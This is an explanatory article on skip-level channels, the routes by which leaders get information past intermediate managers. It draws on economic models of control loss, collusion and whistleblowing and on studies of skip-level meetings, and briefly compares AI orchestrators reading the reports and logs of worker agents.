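# Skip-level channels: how leaders get facts past the layers beneath them

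## Why the top of a hierarchy lacks raw facts, and what a bypass changes

A skip-level channel, or bypass, is any route that carries information to a leader two or more levels up without passing through the managers between. A factory director who eats lunch with the machinists is using one, and so is a clerk who calls the company's fraud hotline. The leader who receives the information is the employee's skip-level leader, and the manager it goes around is the bypassed manager. A layer is any level of the hierarchy between the people who do the work and the leader at the top.

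Kuhlmey (1983), in *A Study of Upward Bypassing in the Process of Vertical Control*, describes an army case in which a captain tells a lieutenant to take a platoon to the rifle range. A sergeant sees the lieutenant ignoring safety requirements and goes to the captain without saying anything to the lieutenant. The captain would probably never have learned of the problem through the regular route, because the lieutenant would have had to report it. Kuhlmey, an army officer who had been on both ends of such episodes, still worried that bypassing the lieutenant could damage the working relationship among all three and weaken control of the whole company.

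Leaders can lose track of what happens at the lower levels even when everyone follows the rules, because managers must shorten what they hear and have reasons to make it sound better than it is.

### Shortening and sweetening

No large organisation could run without shortening messages as they move up. According to the economist Anthony Downs in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), the longer the average message, the fewer people an official can effectively hear from in a given time. A company has 16,807 workers if the leader and every manager have seven direct subordinates and four layers of managers separate the leader from the workers. If each worker writes one page a day and each manager condenses seven pages into one, the leader reads seven pages a day, each standing for 2,401 pages from the shop floor. When one worker mentions a cracked weld, the leader will read about it only if four managers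 in turn keep it in their summaries, and any of them could leave it out while doing the job properly. Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* records Downs's conclusion that when many officials each condense a message before passing it on, the final version differs greatly in quality from the original.

Officials may also make bad news sound better as they pass it up. *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) assumes that officials act in their own interest at least part of the time and depend on their superiors for promotion. Some, whom Downs calls climbers, want more power, income and prestige, while others, the conservers, want to keep what they have. Either type would probably report the cracked weld as a finishing issue that the team has in hand. Officials with better motives may also shade their reports to make a programme or department they are loyal to look good. Downs hypothesised, without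 data, that under many common conditions these distortions accumulate from level to level instead of cancelling out, so that leaders at the top of a tall hierarchy may get a picture that is too rosy and too close to what they already believed.

### The arithmetic of control loss

Oliver Williamson, another economist, gave a formula for how losses accumulate across layers. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) argued that control loss keeps firms from growing without limit. Each subordinate carries out only part of what the manager above intended, and the shares multiply on the way down. The same formula works for facts on the way up. If every layer passes on a share *a* of what matters, then *n* layers pass on *a*ⁿ.

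If each of five layers passes on 90% of the important information it receives, the share left after each layer is 90%, 81%, 73%, 66% and finally 59%. About two fifths is lost, even though no single manager has done badly. The result is very sensitive to the rate. At 80% per layer only 33% gets through, and at 95% it is 77%. Raising every manager from 90% to 95% therefore preserves more than removing two of the layers and keeping the rate at 90%, which yields 73%.

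Gordon Tullock, who also wrote on the economics of bureaucracy, compared the same process to the children's game of whispering a sentence down a line. According to Econlib's *Inside Leviathan*, he argued that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain, and also with the complexity of the message.

The formula is crude. It assumes that every layer loses information at the same rate and that every loss is permanent, though a manager can call back and ask. It also treats all content alike, and there is some evidence against that. *Transmission control through organizational hierarchy*, based on 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments, found that control by results (checking whether a unit hit its figures) carried through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss. Control by watching how people behave showed almost no consistency from one level to the next,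 apparently because it depends on local conditions. The study looked at control passing down, so it applies to news going up only by analogy, though the analogy is a natural one. A sales figure can probably pass up through five layers intact, but the fact that people are cutting corners to reach it probably cannot.

### Downs's remedies

If distortion comes from the chain, a leader can repair the chain or go around it, and Downs considered both. One repair is a message in a fixed form that nobody along the way can reword. Another is a second channel that covers the same ground, so that the leader can compare the two. The more drastic cure is to skip the intermediaries, either by keeping the organisation flat or by using what Downs called bypass devices. His own point about message length implies a drawback to flatness, because with fewer layers each manager has more subordinates and less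 time to hear each one.

Other researchers have looked for remedies within the line of command. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* uses a later version of Williamson's model to simulate hierarchies of 3 to 11 levels, and compares dual hierarchies, mentoring and stronger ties between each manager and the next one down. The tallest hierarchies clearly need a remedy, because if each of eleven layers passes on 90% of what it receives, only 31% gets through.

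Downs argued that leaders need bypasses to check how much distortion the official channels contain, though he granted that a bypass looks wasteful because it duplicates a channel the organisation already pays for. Checking the reports takes much less work than replacing them. The leader of the 16,807 workers cannot read 16,807 pages, but can talk to thirty workers, compare what they say with the seven pages, and learn how far to trust the pages.

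Downs sorted bypasses into five types, which Kuhlmey lists:

- the straight scoop, in which a high official asks someone far below for the facts at first hand;
- the check-out, which tests the waters before an idea goes into practice;
- the end-run, which gets around a boss who refuses to pass something on;
- the speed-up, which avoids slow formal channels;
- the co-option, in which a high official gives subordinates a sense of belonging to the inner circle.

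Only the straight scoop is mainly a way for the leader to get facts. In the co-option, the leader wants goodwill and may learn very little from these conversations, even when everyone enjoys them.

### One measurement

It is hard to test whether a taller hierarchy lets less information through, because organisations rarely record what managers choose not to pass on. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, found a firm that did. In 2006 a European consumer goods company with about 50,000 employees invited its employees to submit ideas for better products and processes through an online form. The system sent each idea to middle managers near the proposer. A manager could judge an idea useful locally, useful to the whole company, both, or neither. A local idea stayed with that manager and colleagues of the same rank. A company-wide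 idea went up to senior managers, who judged it afresh. An idea the manager thought irrelevant went no further, and nobody rechecked it.

The researchers analysed 9,765 of these assessments, from managers in three business units whose hierarchies differed in steepness. They scored steepness by counting the subdivisions in each layer of a unit and giving higher layers more weight, so extra layers and more subdivisions near the top both raised the score. After controlling for the unit's size, the idea's subject and length, the manager's age and length of service, and other factors, they found that managers in steeper units sent fewer ideas up. One more manager at the second-highest level was associated with roughly 10% fewer ideas sent up. Steepness made no visible difference when the same managers decided on local ideas, which no superior would judge.

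The nearly ten thousand assessments are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Steepness varied only between three business units, so any difference between the units other than size might explain the result. Reitzig and Maciejovsky's best measure of an idea's quality was its word counts, and they think the 10% figure is probably specific to this firm. The study also covered ideas, such as one for a better adhesive, rather than problems such as a cracked weld. A manager who drops an idea conceals no failure, so real bad news would probably be passed up less often, though these data can't show it.

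The finding matters partly because a well-known economic argument predicts the reverse. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz reasoned in 1986 that managers who know someone above will recheck a proposal can be more willing to pass on doubtful cases. To see what might override this logic, Reitzig and Maciejovsky had sixty students play employees with either one or two superiors. In each round, a student saw ten ideas of uncertain quality, had enough money to find out the exact quality of six, and decided which ideas to send up. Everyone's pay rose when the organisation made fewer mistakes.

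With no further costs, a second superior made no significant difference to how many ideas the student sent up. In another condition, the student lost 400 units of play money for every bad idea sent up, to represent the fear of looking foolish, and the second superior reduced the number slightly. In the remaining condition, every idea sent up, good or bad, cost 200 units, to represent the paperwork and follow-up questions that a proposal brings. There the second superior cut the number by about two ideas in ten, an effect nearly ten times as large.

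Bother therefore held back more ideas than fear did. But the experimenters set both fees, and set them so that holding ideas back would pay, so the sixty students' choices reveal little about how large either deterrent is in a real office. If the pattern does carry over, a channel that makes speaking up quick and easy may bring in more ideas than one that only promises protection.

### What the middle layer does well

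A bypass usually delivers raw material, meaning first-hand facts, records or statements that nobody has yet condensed or checked. Managers in the middle turn this into something a leader can use. They condense it, as in the company with the 16,807 pages. They add context that the source may lack, as when the sergeant at the rifle range didn't know whether the lieutenant had permission to vary the drill. They also vet it, checking its source, reliability and context before anyone bases a decision on it. A bypass removes all of this work along with the distortion, and when leaders believe unvetted material that has come straight to the top, the failure is called stovepiping.

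Sah and Stiglitz's model shows how checking by managers filters projects. Suppose that each manager approves 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, and that their mistakes are independent. If two managers must both approve a project, 64% of good projects and 4% of bad ones get through. If approval from either one is enough, 96% of good projects and 36% of bad ones get through. Opening a bypass moves an organisation from something like the first arrangement towards the second, so more true alarms reach the leader, along with many more false ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed alarm does compared with a false one, and on whether anybody checks the alarms after they arrive.

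The bypassed layer may also do nothing useful. Kuhlmey cites the writers Dyer and Dyer, who advised leaders whose people keep going around a layer to look for the fault in the layer, then either abolish it or make the bypass official.

### Four questions for any channel

Organisations have several official ways to get around the layers of a hierarchy. In a skip-level meeting, a leader talks with the people who work for the leader's own subordinates. Leaders also go and look for themselves or send an observer. On a gemba walk, for example, a leader visits the place where people do the work to watch it and ask questions. An andon cord, which can also be a button, lets any worker on a production line signal a fault and stop the line if nobody fixes it in time. Anonymous reporting lines let people complain without giving their names. An inspector general audits and investigates a public body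 from within and reports directly to its head.

These look quite different, but asking the same four questions about each one shows how it works and where it is likely to fail.

A leader who starts a skip-level exchange learns only about what they thought to ask. A channel that waits for employees to start the exchange depends on voice, their choice to speak up with a concern or idea, and hierarchy itself discourages voice. In a survey of 40 employees that Reitzig and Maciejovsky cite, respondents gave hierarchical structure as a reason for silence in a fifth of the cases.

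Skip-level channels differ in what they carry. A light above a workstation and a two-hour conversation both provide raw information, but the light can hardly mislead anyone or explain anything.

Who vets it? Sometimes a trained investigator does, and sometimes only the leader, who may be busy, flattered or angry.

A bypassed manager who knows what was reported can correct errors or supply missing context, but can also work out who spoke. Keeping the manager uninformed prevents both, and the manager may react badly on finding out later.

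In their usual form, the five channels compare as follows.

| Channel | Who starts it | What it carries | Who vets it | Does the bypassed manager learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip-level meeting | Usually the leader | Opinions, worries and ideas, in conversation | The leader, if anyone | Knows of the meeting, often not of what people said |
| Visit or sent observer | The leader | What the visitor sees and hears at the workplace | The visitor, by looking and asking | Usually, though some visits come unannounced |
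| Andon cord | Any worker on the line | A signal that something is wrong at one station | The team leader who comes to look | At once |
| Anonymous reporting line | An employee, sometimes an outsider | An allegation, often with few details | Compliance staff or investigators | Often only when an inquiry begins, if at all |
| Inspector general | A complainant, the leader or the inspector | Findings from records and interviews | The inspector's own staff | Usually, at the latest when the findings come out |

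Teams of AI agents raise the same questions. An orchestrator is an AI agent that splits a task, hands the parts to other agents, called workers or subagents, and combines what they return. Each worker finishes by returning a worker report, a short message on what it did and found. The worker log, also called a trace or a trajectory, is the full record of its steps, its tool calls and the output of those tools. No manager stands between the two agents, but the report condenses the log roughly as a manager's one page condenses the seven beneath it, and the same sorts of things can drop out. However, an orchestrator can often open the log at will, without a meeting, a journey or a worker brave enough to speak. It still needs the capacity to read, so Downs's point about long messages applies to an orchestrator with forty logs as much as to an official with forty subordinates.

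## What economic models say about going over a manager's head

The managers in Williamson's formula lose information unintentionally. Later economists asked what happens when a manager benefits from the loss. Their models usually reduce the hierarchy to an owner, a supervisor or manager, and a worker. A skip-level channel lets the worker communicate directly with the owner, and whether the owner should want one depends largely on how the person in the middle reacts.

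### A supervisor with a reason to keep quiet

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985; journal version 1986) describes a worker who makes pieces for an owner, some of them faulty. The owner can count the pieces but can't judge their quality in time to base pay on it, so the owner hires a supervisor to test a sample and report the faults. This works very well if nobody can make secret payments. The owner docks the worker's pay for each bad batch but pays the supervisor a flat wage whatever the sample shows, so the supervisor has no reason to lie.

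Suppose the worker and the supervisor can do each other favours that the owner never sees, and the owner docks the worker 10 for a bad batch. The worker would give up anything short of 10 to have the batch pass, and a supervisor on a flat wage loses nothing by passing it. If they settle on a favour worth 6, the worker is better off by 4 and the supervisor by 6, and the owner is paying the supervisor for a worthless report.

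To prevent this, the owner has to make an honest report worth as much as the largest bribe, which means paying the supervisor 10 for each bad batch reported. If one batch in five is bad, the rewards average 2 a batch. The owner could cut the flat wage by 2 and lose nothing if the supervisor didn't mind an uncertain income. Tirole assumes that supervisors do mind, so the owner must pay them extra for the uncertainty. The result depends heavily on that assumption, because a supervisor who was indifferent to risk could in effect rent the business from the owner for a fixed sum, as long as everyone could see the profits, and would then look for faults unprompted.

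The owner could also dock the worker only 5. That halves the bribe and the reward, but also the worker's reason to take care. Tirole thought side deals help explain why pay schemes in hierarchies are so limited and why hierarchies run on impersonal rules.

Even honest reports may not be enough. If the owner takes 10 from the worker and gives 10 to the supervisor, the two can agree in advance that the supervisor will hand the money back, and the worker can be as careless as before. Tirole concluded that when the owner sees only the number of pieces delivered, the owner gains nothing by hiring a supervisor who can make such deals.

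A second source of facts lowers what the owner must pay for an honest report, which is the economic case for a bypass. Suppose another worker on the line would tell the owner about a bad batch half the time. The careless worker then loses the 10 half the time whatever the supervisor does, so a clean report is worth only 5 to that worker, and the owner can get an honest report for 5 instead of 10. The second worker needn't be more trustworthy than the supervisor, as long as the careless worker can't easily bribe both.

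It is hard to know how common such deals are, because they mostly involve favours rather than cash. Tirole relied partly on the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly usually sided with their employees and revealed very little about their shops. Crozier studied two French public bodies more than sixty years ago, so his findings are evidence that supervisors hide information, but little evidence of how often they do.

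Rewarding supervisors may also cost more than the example suggests, because the owner can't tell who is corrupt. Kofman and Lawarree (1996) pointed out in *On the optimality of allowing collusion* that the owner has to reward honest auditors as well as dishonest ones for refusing a bribe. If one supervisor in four would take a bribe, three quarters of the money goes to people who would have reported the fault anyway, and the owner may do better to let some faults stay hidden. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added a deal in which the worker pays the supervisor to stop looking. If the supervisor stops looking, a second worker would still see the bad batch.

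Felli and Hortala-Vallve (2015), in *Collusion, Blackmail and Whistle-Blowing*, found a way for an owner to prevent side deals between a worker and a supervisor at no cost. In their model, an able worker hides that ability because weak workers get easier terms. To strike a deal, the worker has to talk to the supervisor, which can reveal the secret. Suppose passing for weak is worth 10 to the worker, and breaking the deal would cost the supervisor 3. The owner promises 13 to any supervisor who reports a deal. The worker knows the supervisor would accept, so the worker never proposes a deal and the owner never has to pay.

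But the promise also lets the supervisor demand money from an innocent worker by threatening to report a deal that never happened. Felli and Hortala-Vallve propose letting the worker report the threat to the owner, which opens a skip-level channel. This assumes that the owner knows what the supervisor would lose by breaking a deal. If the supervisor and worker have been friends for twenty years, 3 won't be enough to get the supervisor to break it.

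A direct line is not always best, either. In *Collusion and delegation under information control*, Asseyer (2020) models an owner who chooses what the supervisor sees, and finds that the owner should deal with the worker only through the supervisor if the supervisor has a large budget or the work is worth little.

Paying for reports makes the most sense when they concern physical facts. According to Cont's *Monitoring with Collusion and the Value of Information*, the owner generally does better with evidence that a supervisor can hide but can't forge than with the supervisor's word alone. For example, a supervisor can show the owner a faulty piece. If the owner paid 10 just for the supervisor's opinion that a batch was bad, the supervisor could claim the payment for good batches too.

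### The weak manager's choice of worker

A worker who can speak directly to the owner may talk about the manager instead of the work, and managers know this. In *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication*, Friebel and Raith (2004) argued that this gives weak managers a reason to hire weak people, and that a strict chain of command removes that reason.

In their model, an owner hires a manager without knowing whether the manager is any good. The manager then recruits and trains a worker, and can raise or lower the chance that the worker turns out strong. A strong worker under a weak manager can prove who is better, for instance with an old memo in which the worker recommended a more profitable investment than the manager chose. The proof reaches the owner with probability φ, which is 0 under a strict chain of command and 1 if the channel is fully open. If the owner sees the proof,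 the worker gets the manager's job. Otherwise the owner keeps the manager if the manager's unit succeeded and hires a new one if it failed.

Suppose a weak manager's unit succeeds 40% of the time with a strong worker and 20% with a weak one. Under a strict chain of command, the strong worker doubles the manager's chance of keeping the job. With an open channel, the manager survives only if the unit succeeds and proof of the manager's weakness fails to arrive. If φ is the chance that the proof arrives, the manager's chance of survival with a strong worker is (1 − φ) × 40%. At φ = 0.5 that is 20%, the same as with a weak worker, and at any higher φ the weak worker is the safer hire. A good manager doesn't face this risk, because workers in the model can withhold proof but can't forge it, an assumption that leaves out malicious complaints.

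For example, suppose a strong hire adds 10 to the unit's output, a weak hire adds 4, and the option of replacing a poor manager with a better worker is worth 3.

| Under a weak manager | Strong hire | Weak hire |
|---|---|---|
| Strict chain of command | 10 | 4 |
| Open channel | 10 + 3 = 13 | 4 |

The option to go over a manager's head is worth nothing if the worker is weak, because a weak worker has nothing to show by using it. An owner who opens the channel hoping to raise the payoff from 10 to 13 may therefore end up with 4 if the manager hires a weak worker. If weak managers still hire strong people a share *x* of the time, the owner gets 13*x* + 4(1 − *x*) on average, which is at least 10 only if *x* is at least two thirds.

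The example makes open channels look worse than the model does. Finding good people takes effort, so weak managers won't always hire them even under a chain of command. Most managers may also be good. If one in five is weak, and every weak one responds to the open channel by hiring badly, the average falls from 10 to 8.8.

Friebel and Raith proved that a complete chain of command beats complete openness when the owner has no control over hiring, the future counts for no more than the present, and openness has no benefit except exposing bad managers. (If the future counts for a great deal, the owner may want a weak manager to hire badly, since the unit then fails and the manager is removed sooner.) The third condition probably fails quite often, because a worker who can reach the owner can also report other problems, such as a cracked weld. If such news were worth 2 per unit, the average with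 an open channel would rise from 8.8 to 10.8, and the owner would be better off with the channel. Sometimes the best arrangement is a channel that lets only some complaints through.

So the argument depends on the channel carrying judgments of the manager. It seems not to apply to a channel that carries only facts about the work, but those facts are hard to separate from judgments of the manager. For example, a report of a cracked weld that the manager chose to ignore also gives leaders a good reason to replace the manager.

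Friebel and Raith considered several other ways to ease a weak manager's fear of being replaced. One is severance pay for a manager who loses the job although the unit did well. If it covers everything the manager would lose, the owner can open the channel fully, but this may cost too much where managers earn far more than their workers. Having a personnel department do the hiring helps only partly, because managers usually know best whom they need and still influence their subordinates' careers. A rule against promoting people into their own boss's job removes much of the worker's motive for going over the manager's head, but the owner can still fire the manager on the worker's evidence. Promotion by seniority protects the manager better.

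A job guarantee also makes it safe for managers to hire strong people. Friebel and Raith cite the economist Lorne Carmichael, who explained academic tenure as a way to let professors hire people better than themselves without risking their own jobs. But a guarantee also prevents the owner from getting rid of a bad manager. Rotating workers between managers has mixed effects, because each manager then has less to fear from a strong hire but also less to gain from one.

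The theory is much better developed than the evidence for it. Friebel and Raith quote management writers who warn that bypassed managers become resentful, and they cite a survey of 305 firms in which only 9% had subordinates appraise their bosses. But firms could avoid such appraisals for many reasons unrelated to the theory. The closest thing to direct support is a remark by two management writers, South and Matejka, that weak managers avoid choosing people who would show them up. The theory predicts that managers hire worse people after a firm opens a channel to the top, and none of this evidence measures whether they do.

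Even a channel that carries only facts can change how hard people work. Ting, a political scientist, modelled an employee who works on a project and a manager who approves or rejects it and can discipline the employee. A politician can overrule the manager if the employee reveals the project's quality. Protecting the employee from discipline always helps if the manager tends to reject projects. But if the manager tends to approve them, the lost effort may outweigh the information gained, and the politician may do best to ban going over the manager's head.

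*Whistle-Blowing and Incentives in Firms* describes a top manager who plans to overstate earnings and a division manager who is more likely to have evidence of it when the division has done badly. The top manager may then pay for the division manager's silence. If a good year earns the division manager a bonus of 10 and a bad year brings hush money averaging 4, a good year is effectively worth only 6 more than a bad one.

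### A channel that hardly anyone uses

Fear of exposure can also keep a manager honest. Suppose a manager gains *g* by hiding a fault and loses *F* if the owner learns of it, which happens with probability *p*. The expected loss is *pF*, so a manager who weighs only the gain against this loss stays honest when *pF* ≥ *g*. If *g* is 10 and *F* is 50, *p* must be at least 0.2. The owner could reach that probability by checking one unit in five at random, or through a skip-level channel if workers reported 40% of hidden faults and the owner followed up half of the reports.

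If the channel works, managers hide nothing and people rarely call it, so counting calls is a poor way to judge it. People also rarely call a channel that everyone is afraid to use. An owner can tell the two apart by inspecting a few units directly for faults that nobody reported.

The formula also suggests that the owner can spend less on checking by raising *F*. With a loss of 500, a 2% chance of exposure is enough. But *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) showed that a heavier punishment raises the bribe a manager may offer the auditor. A manager who faces a loss of 500 will pay an auditor who finds the fault up to 500 to hide it. Keeping the auditor honest therefore costs the owner more, and the harshest punishment isn't the best one. A direct line from the worker to the owner avoids part of this problem, though the manager can still try to buy the worker's silence.

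When the penalty *F* is smaller than the gain *g*, no amount of checking will deter the manager. A manager who gains 10 by hiding a fault and loses 8 if exposed is better off hiding it, even when the owner is certain to find out. In this model, a reporting channel without real penalties is useless. Krügel and Uhl (2023), in *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire*, concluded that such a channel can do harm, and that companies that preach zero tolerance without practising it may increase misconduct.

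The other weak point is *p*, which depends on the owner still taking reports seriously. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017) tested this in a laboratory experiment. When employees could easily get protection, they made more true reports but also more false ones. The false reports weakened prosecutors' incentive to investigate, which weakened deterrence. In the example, if false reports led the owner to follow up a quarter of complaints instead of half, workers would have to report 80% of hidden faults to keep *p* at 0.2. They may well report fewer, since a manager who can guess who spoke can retaliate. Some designs for anonymous lines address this by masking complaints at random.

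Too much whistleblowing can do harm even when nobody lies. *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy* (2014) applies the idea to American courts, where higher courts can review only a few of the decisions below them. A lower-court judge who publicly dissents from colleagues acts as a whistleblower. In the model, whistleblowing is most informative when it is rare, and past a certain point more of it makes lower courts comply less. A whistleblower who wants exactly what the higher court wants dissents too often.

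*Signaling and Counter-Signaling in the Judicial Hierarchy* (2015), by the same three political scientists, Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, describes a test of the idea on cases that a full appeals court can choose to rehear. They found the influence of judges' signals striking because such rehearings are rare. This is some of the best evidence that a seldom-used threat can matter, but federal judges are unusually sheltered. They keep their jobs and salaries when they dissent, while a worker who reports a manager may depend on that manager for both.

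## Skip-level meetings

In a skip-level meeting, a manager's boss asks the manager's workers how the work is going. They depend on the manager for their jobs and salaries, so they may never go over the manager's head, but they might give the boss a straight answer if asked. *Skip-Level Meetings* (Blacher, 2026) uses the term only for small, two-way conversations meant to build a relationship. This excludes town halls, where a leader mostly talks to a large audience.

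Managers write a great deal about skip-level meetings, but researchers have hardly studied them. Blacher's Google search for the exact phrase in August 2026 returned about 71,400 results. The same search of article titles on Google Scholar returned five, none from a peer-reviewed journal. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from research on related subjects, such as why employees speak up and how managers react when someone goes around them.

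### How the meeting runs

The leader usually sends the invitation. Inviting everyone at a given level is safer than inviting a few, because then nobody can read anything into a name on the leader's calendar, but it takes more time. A leader with seven managers, each with seven subordinates, can meet each of the 49 for half an hour every quarter in about two hours a week. Doing the same for the 343 people one layer further down would take 13 hours a week. Leaders can therefore meet everyone only in the layer directly below their own managers, and can meet only a sample of the people lower down.

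Blacher surveyed 25 first-tier software engineering managers at American technology firms. Most of the skip-level meetings in the survey were one-to-one conversations that the bypassed manager did not attend. The next most common kind brought several teams together, usually with their managers in the room. Meetings with one whole team were rare. Blacher thought this was a missed opportunity, because these meetings take less of the leader's time than one-to-ones and teammates can add context to what the others say.

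Not all leaders set an agenda for skip-level meetings. According to Blacher, a 2023 master's thesis by Zebroski found that employees often reported having no agenda, that their direct managers often didn't know about the meeting beforehand, and that the two often didn't discuss it afterwards. An agenda gives the bypassed manager a chance to add useful information in advance, such as that the team has just lost its most experienced member or that the leader already turned down the request for new test equipment in March.

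The leader also has to decide what to promise about confidentiality. Leaders may have to break a promise of complete secrecy, because they have to act if they hear about theft or harassment. A more workable promise is to pass on the point without the name, though this protects people less than it seems to. If somebody in a team of six complains that the manager rewrites everyone's code at night, the manager has six suspects, and a complaint about a review that only two people attended narrows them to two. Leaders can protect people better by waiting until they have met the whole team and then raising only what several people mentioned.

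After the meeting, the leader can tell the bypassed manager what came up and what, if anything, the leader agreed to do. This is courteous, and it is also the leader's main chance to check what the employee said before acting on it. The manager may know that the missing equipment arrives on Thursday, or that the employee who complained about the new schedule had asked for it.

### Why people hold back from the boss's boss

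Inviting people to speak doesn't make them feel free to do so. *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (Detert and Treviño, 2010) draws on 89 interviews with employees at several levels of a multinational technology company. They worked in two manufacturing units and two research and development units that had given very different answers to a company survey about speaking up. When employees explained why speaking up seemed risky or pointless, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate bosses.

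Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, a summary of the study, reports that employees' reasons for staying silent differed between immediate bosses and skip-level leaders. When employees talked about the immediate boss, futility came up about 1.8 times as often as fear, and they meant that the boss lacked the power to do anything. With skip-level leaders, fear came up more often than futility, and employees who did think speaking up was futile meant that the leader could act but wouldn't bother. Much of the fear was closer to a habit of deference that people bring to work than a response to anything a particular leader had done, so a skip-level leader who is as warm as an approachable supervisor will probably still hear less.

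Kuhlmey noted, however, that a soldier may find it easier to talk to a higher commander than to the captain, who controls the soldier's everyday life. Distant leaders are more imposing, but they are less able to make someone's daily life difficult.

Reluctance to speak can matter as much as the number of meetings. Suppose one worker in ten knows about a cracked weld. A leader who talks to thirty workers picked at random has a 96% chance of meeting at least one who knows. But if only one in five of those who know would mention it, the chance of hearing about the weld falls to 45%. Talking to sixty workers would raise it to about 70%. Getting two in five to speak would have about the same effect with only thirty workers, without taking more of the leader's time.

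Detert and Treviño's study found that formal channels may make people less candid. Employees can take open-door policies, hotlines and scripted skip-level meetings as a sign that speaking up must be dangerous, because otherwise the company wouldn't need them. One employee asked, "Who pays the ombudsman's salary?" The evidence for this effect is thin. The interviews covered one company, and a company whose staff are already frightened has more reason to set up such channels, so fear and formal channels could occur together even if the channels did no harm.

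The study also suggests who should hold the meeting. Leaders who could settle a unit's main uncertainties had the most influence on its willingness to speak. These were plant directors in manufacturing and division heads in research and development. Employees have less reason to think anything will come of a conversation with a leader from another level, even one who may be easier to schedule.

### Where voice has to go to do any good

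Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013), in *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, tested whether it matters whom employees speak up to. They first asked 117 managers and professionals to describe times they had spoken up to their boss, to a coworker and to a manager elsewhere in the organisation. In half of the cases involving a boss, people chose the boss because he or she could decide or pay for something, compared with 21% of the cases involving a coworker.

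Respondents also prepared more before approaching managers they didn't work for. Where the researchers could trace the order of conversations, respondents had already discussed the issue with someone else in 11% of cases when they went to a coworker, 46% when they went to their boss, and 70% when they went to another unit's manager. If the same holds for skip-level leaders, what they hear is less raw than it seems, because employees will have tried out the story on colleagues and dropped the parts that sounded weak. This probably improves the ideas, but it probably also removes some half-formed worries that a leader would have wanted to hear.

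The larger part of the research covered 801 employees and their managers in 93 branches of nine credit unions, which are member-owned banks. Each branch had 5 to 15 employees. On a list of coworkers and managers, employees marked everyone they spoke up to with ideas for improvement. About a year later, senior executives rated each branch's performance, and the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.97 points across branches.

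A branch's rating was 0.20 points higher for each additional subordinate who spoke up to the branch manager, and 0.12 points higher for each additional employee from another branch who did so. A branch where 50% of the possible pairs of coworkers shared ideas was rated about 0.16 points lower than one where 40% did, and branches where people took their ideas to one or two popular colleagues also did worse. This is probably because colleagues can sympathise but usually can't change anything.

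The researchers also expected a branch to perform worse when its employees took ideas to managers elsewhere, because its own manager would miss out on them. They found no sign of this, with an estimate of −0.03, well within the margin of error. That is mildly reassuring for bypassed managers, although credit union staff seldom spoke up outside their own branch.

These figures are adjusted for the manager's past performance, staff satisfaction and several other things, but a well-run branch may attract ideas as well as benefit from them. The 0.20 fell to 0.14 and became only marginally significant once the researchers also adjusted for friendships and for who asked whom for advice. Nobody in the study was speaking to a skip-level leader, so the results apply to skip-level meetings only if what matters is the listener's power to act. The written accounts from the 117 managers and professionals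 support that assumption. Burris et al. (2022) also support it, with evidence that the effect of speaking up on the speaker's own performance depends on the listener's rank and competence.

The number of different people who spoke up predicted performance, but how often they spoke up did not improve the prediction. So a leader with ten free half-hours would probably learn more from meeting ten people once each than from meeting two people five times each.

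### What bypassed managers think of it

All but one of Blacher's 25 managers supported skip-level meetings, although the theory of the threatened manager implies that they should dislike them. Of the 23 whose own subordinates had met with their boss this way, 19 valued the meetings, and three liked the idea but not how their company carried it out. Most preferred not to attend. One called the meeting their engineers' "time to shine", and another said the practice brought them better feedback. Some had learned things from their boss that their subordinates would never have told them directly.

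The important factor seemed to be whether the leader talked to the manager afterwards. Blacher asked about misalignment, where the leader and the manager tell the team different things.

| The bypassed manager's part | Managers | Valued the meetings | Worried that the meetings caused misalignment | Worried that informal talks with the leader did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed out of the meeting, joined the follow-up | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
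| Stayed out of both | 7 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Attended, and joined the follow-up | 8 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

One of the eight managers who missed the meeting but joined the follow-up had the worry, compared with four of the seven who missed both. Following up is sensible anyway, but this is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Two of those four called their worry minor, and for one of the seven it was unclear whether the follow-up had included the manager. Even without these problems, the gap could easily be luck. If the five worried managers had been distributed at random among the fifteen, one or none of them would have been in the follow-up group about one time in ten.

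The bottom row of the table shows that none of the eight managers who attended worried about the meeting itself, but six worried about informal conversations between their subordinates and the leader. Blacher suggests that employees who couldn't speak freely in front of their manager did so in the corridor instead. But these were mostly large meetings of several teams, so the size of the audience could equally have kept people quiet.

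All four managers who disliked the meetings in practice complained about their own boss's behaviour. For example, the boss rarely followed up, or dismissed an idea and later presented it as their own. Three of the four also disliked the arrangement about attending. Two were left out but wanted to be in the room, and one attended but wanted to stay out. A leader can easily ask managers which they prefer. Blacher also looked for patterns by age and cultural background, but with only four unhappy managers, a single extra answer could create or erase any of them, and Blacher presents them only as leads for further research.

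The sample also limits the findings. Blacher chose the 25 respondents to be varied, not representative. All answered an online survey and worked at American technology firms with at least 100 employees. People with reason to resent the practice may have been more or less willing to take part. Most respondents were also judging meetings they hadn't attended, so they could report that nothing had gone wrong for them, but not whether their subordinates had told the leader anything true or important.

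### Invited and uninvited

Other research finds managers much less relaxed about being bypassed. According to Blacher, an experiment in China and Japan by Yang, Li and Sekiguchi found that managers felt their power and status threatened when a subordinate spoke to someone above them, particularly if the managers doubted their own strength or authority. In one field study and two experiments published in 2012, Burris found that managers rated employees who spoke up in a challenging way as worse performers than those who spoke up supportively, and backed their ideas less. Burris did not compare speaking to the boss with going over the boss's head, so the finding applies to bypassing only to the extent that it comes across as a challenge. Managers who feel threatened by a bypass also have the motive that leads weak managers in Friebel and Raith's model to hire weak workers.

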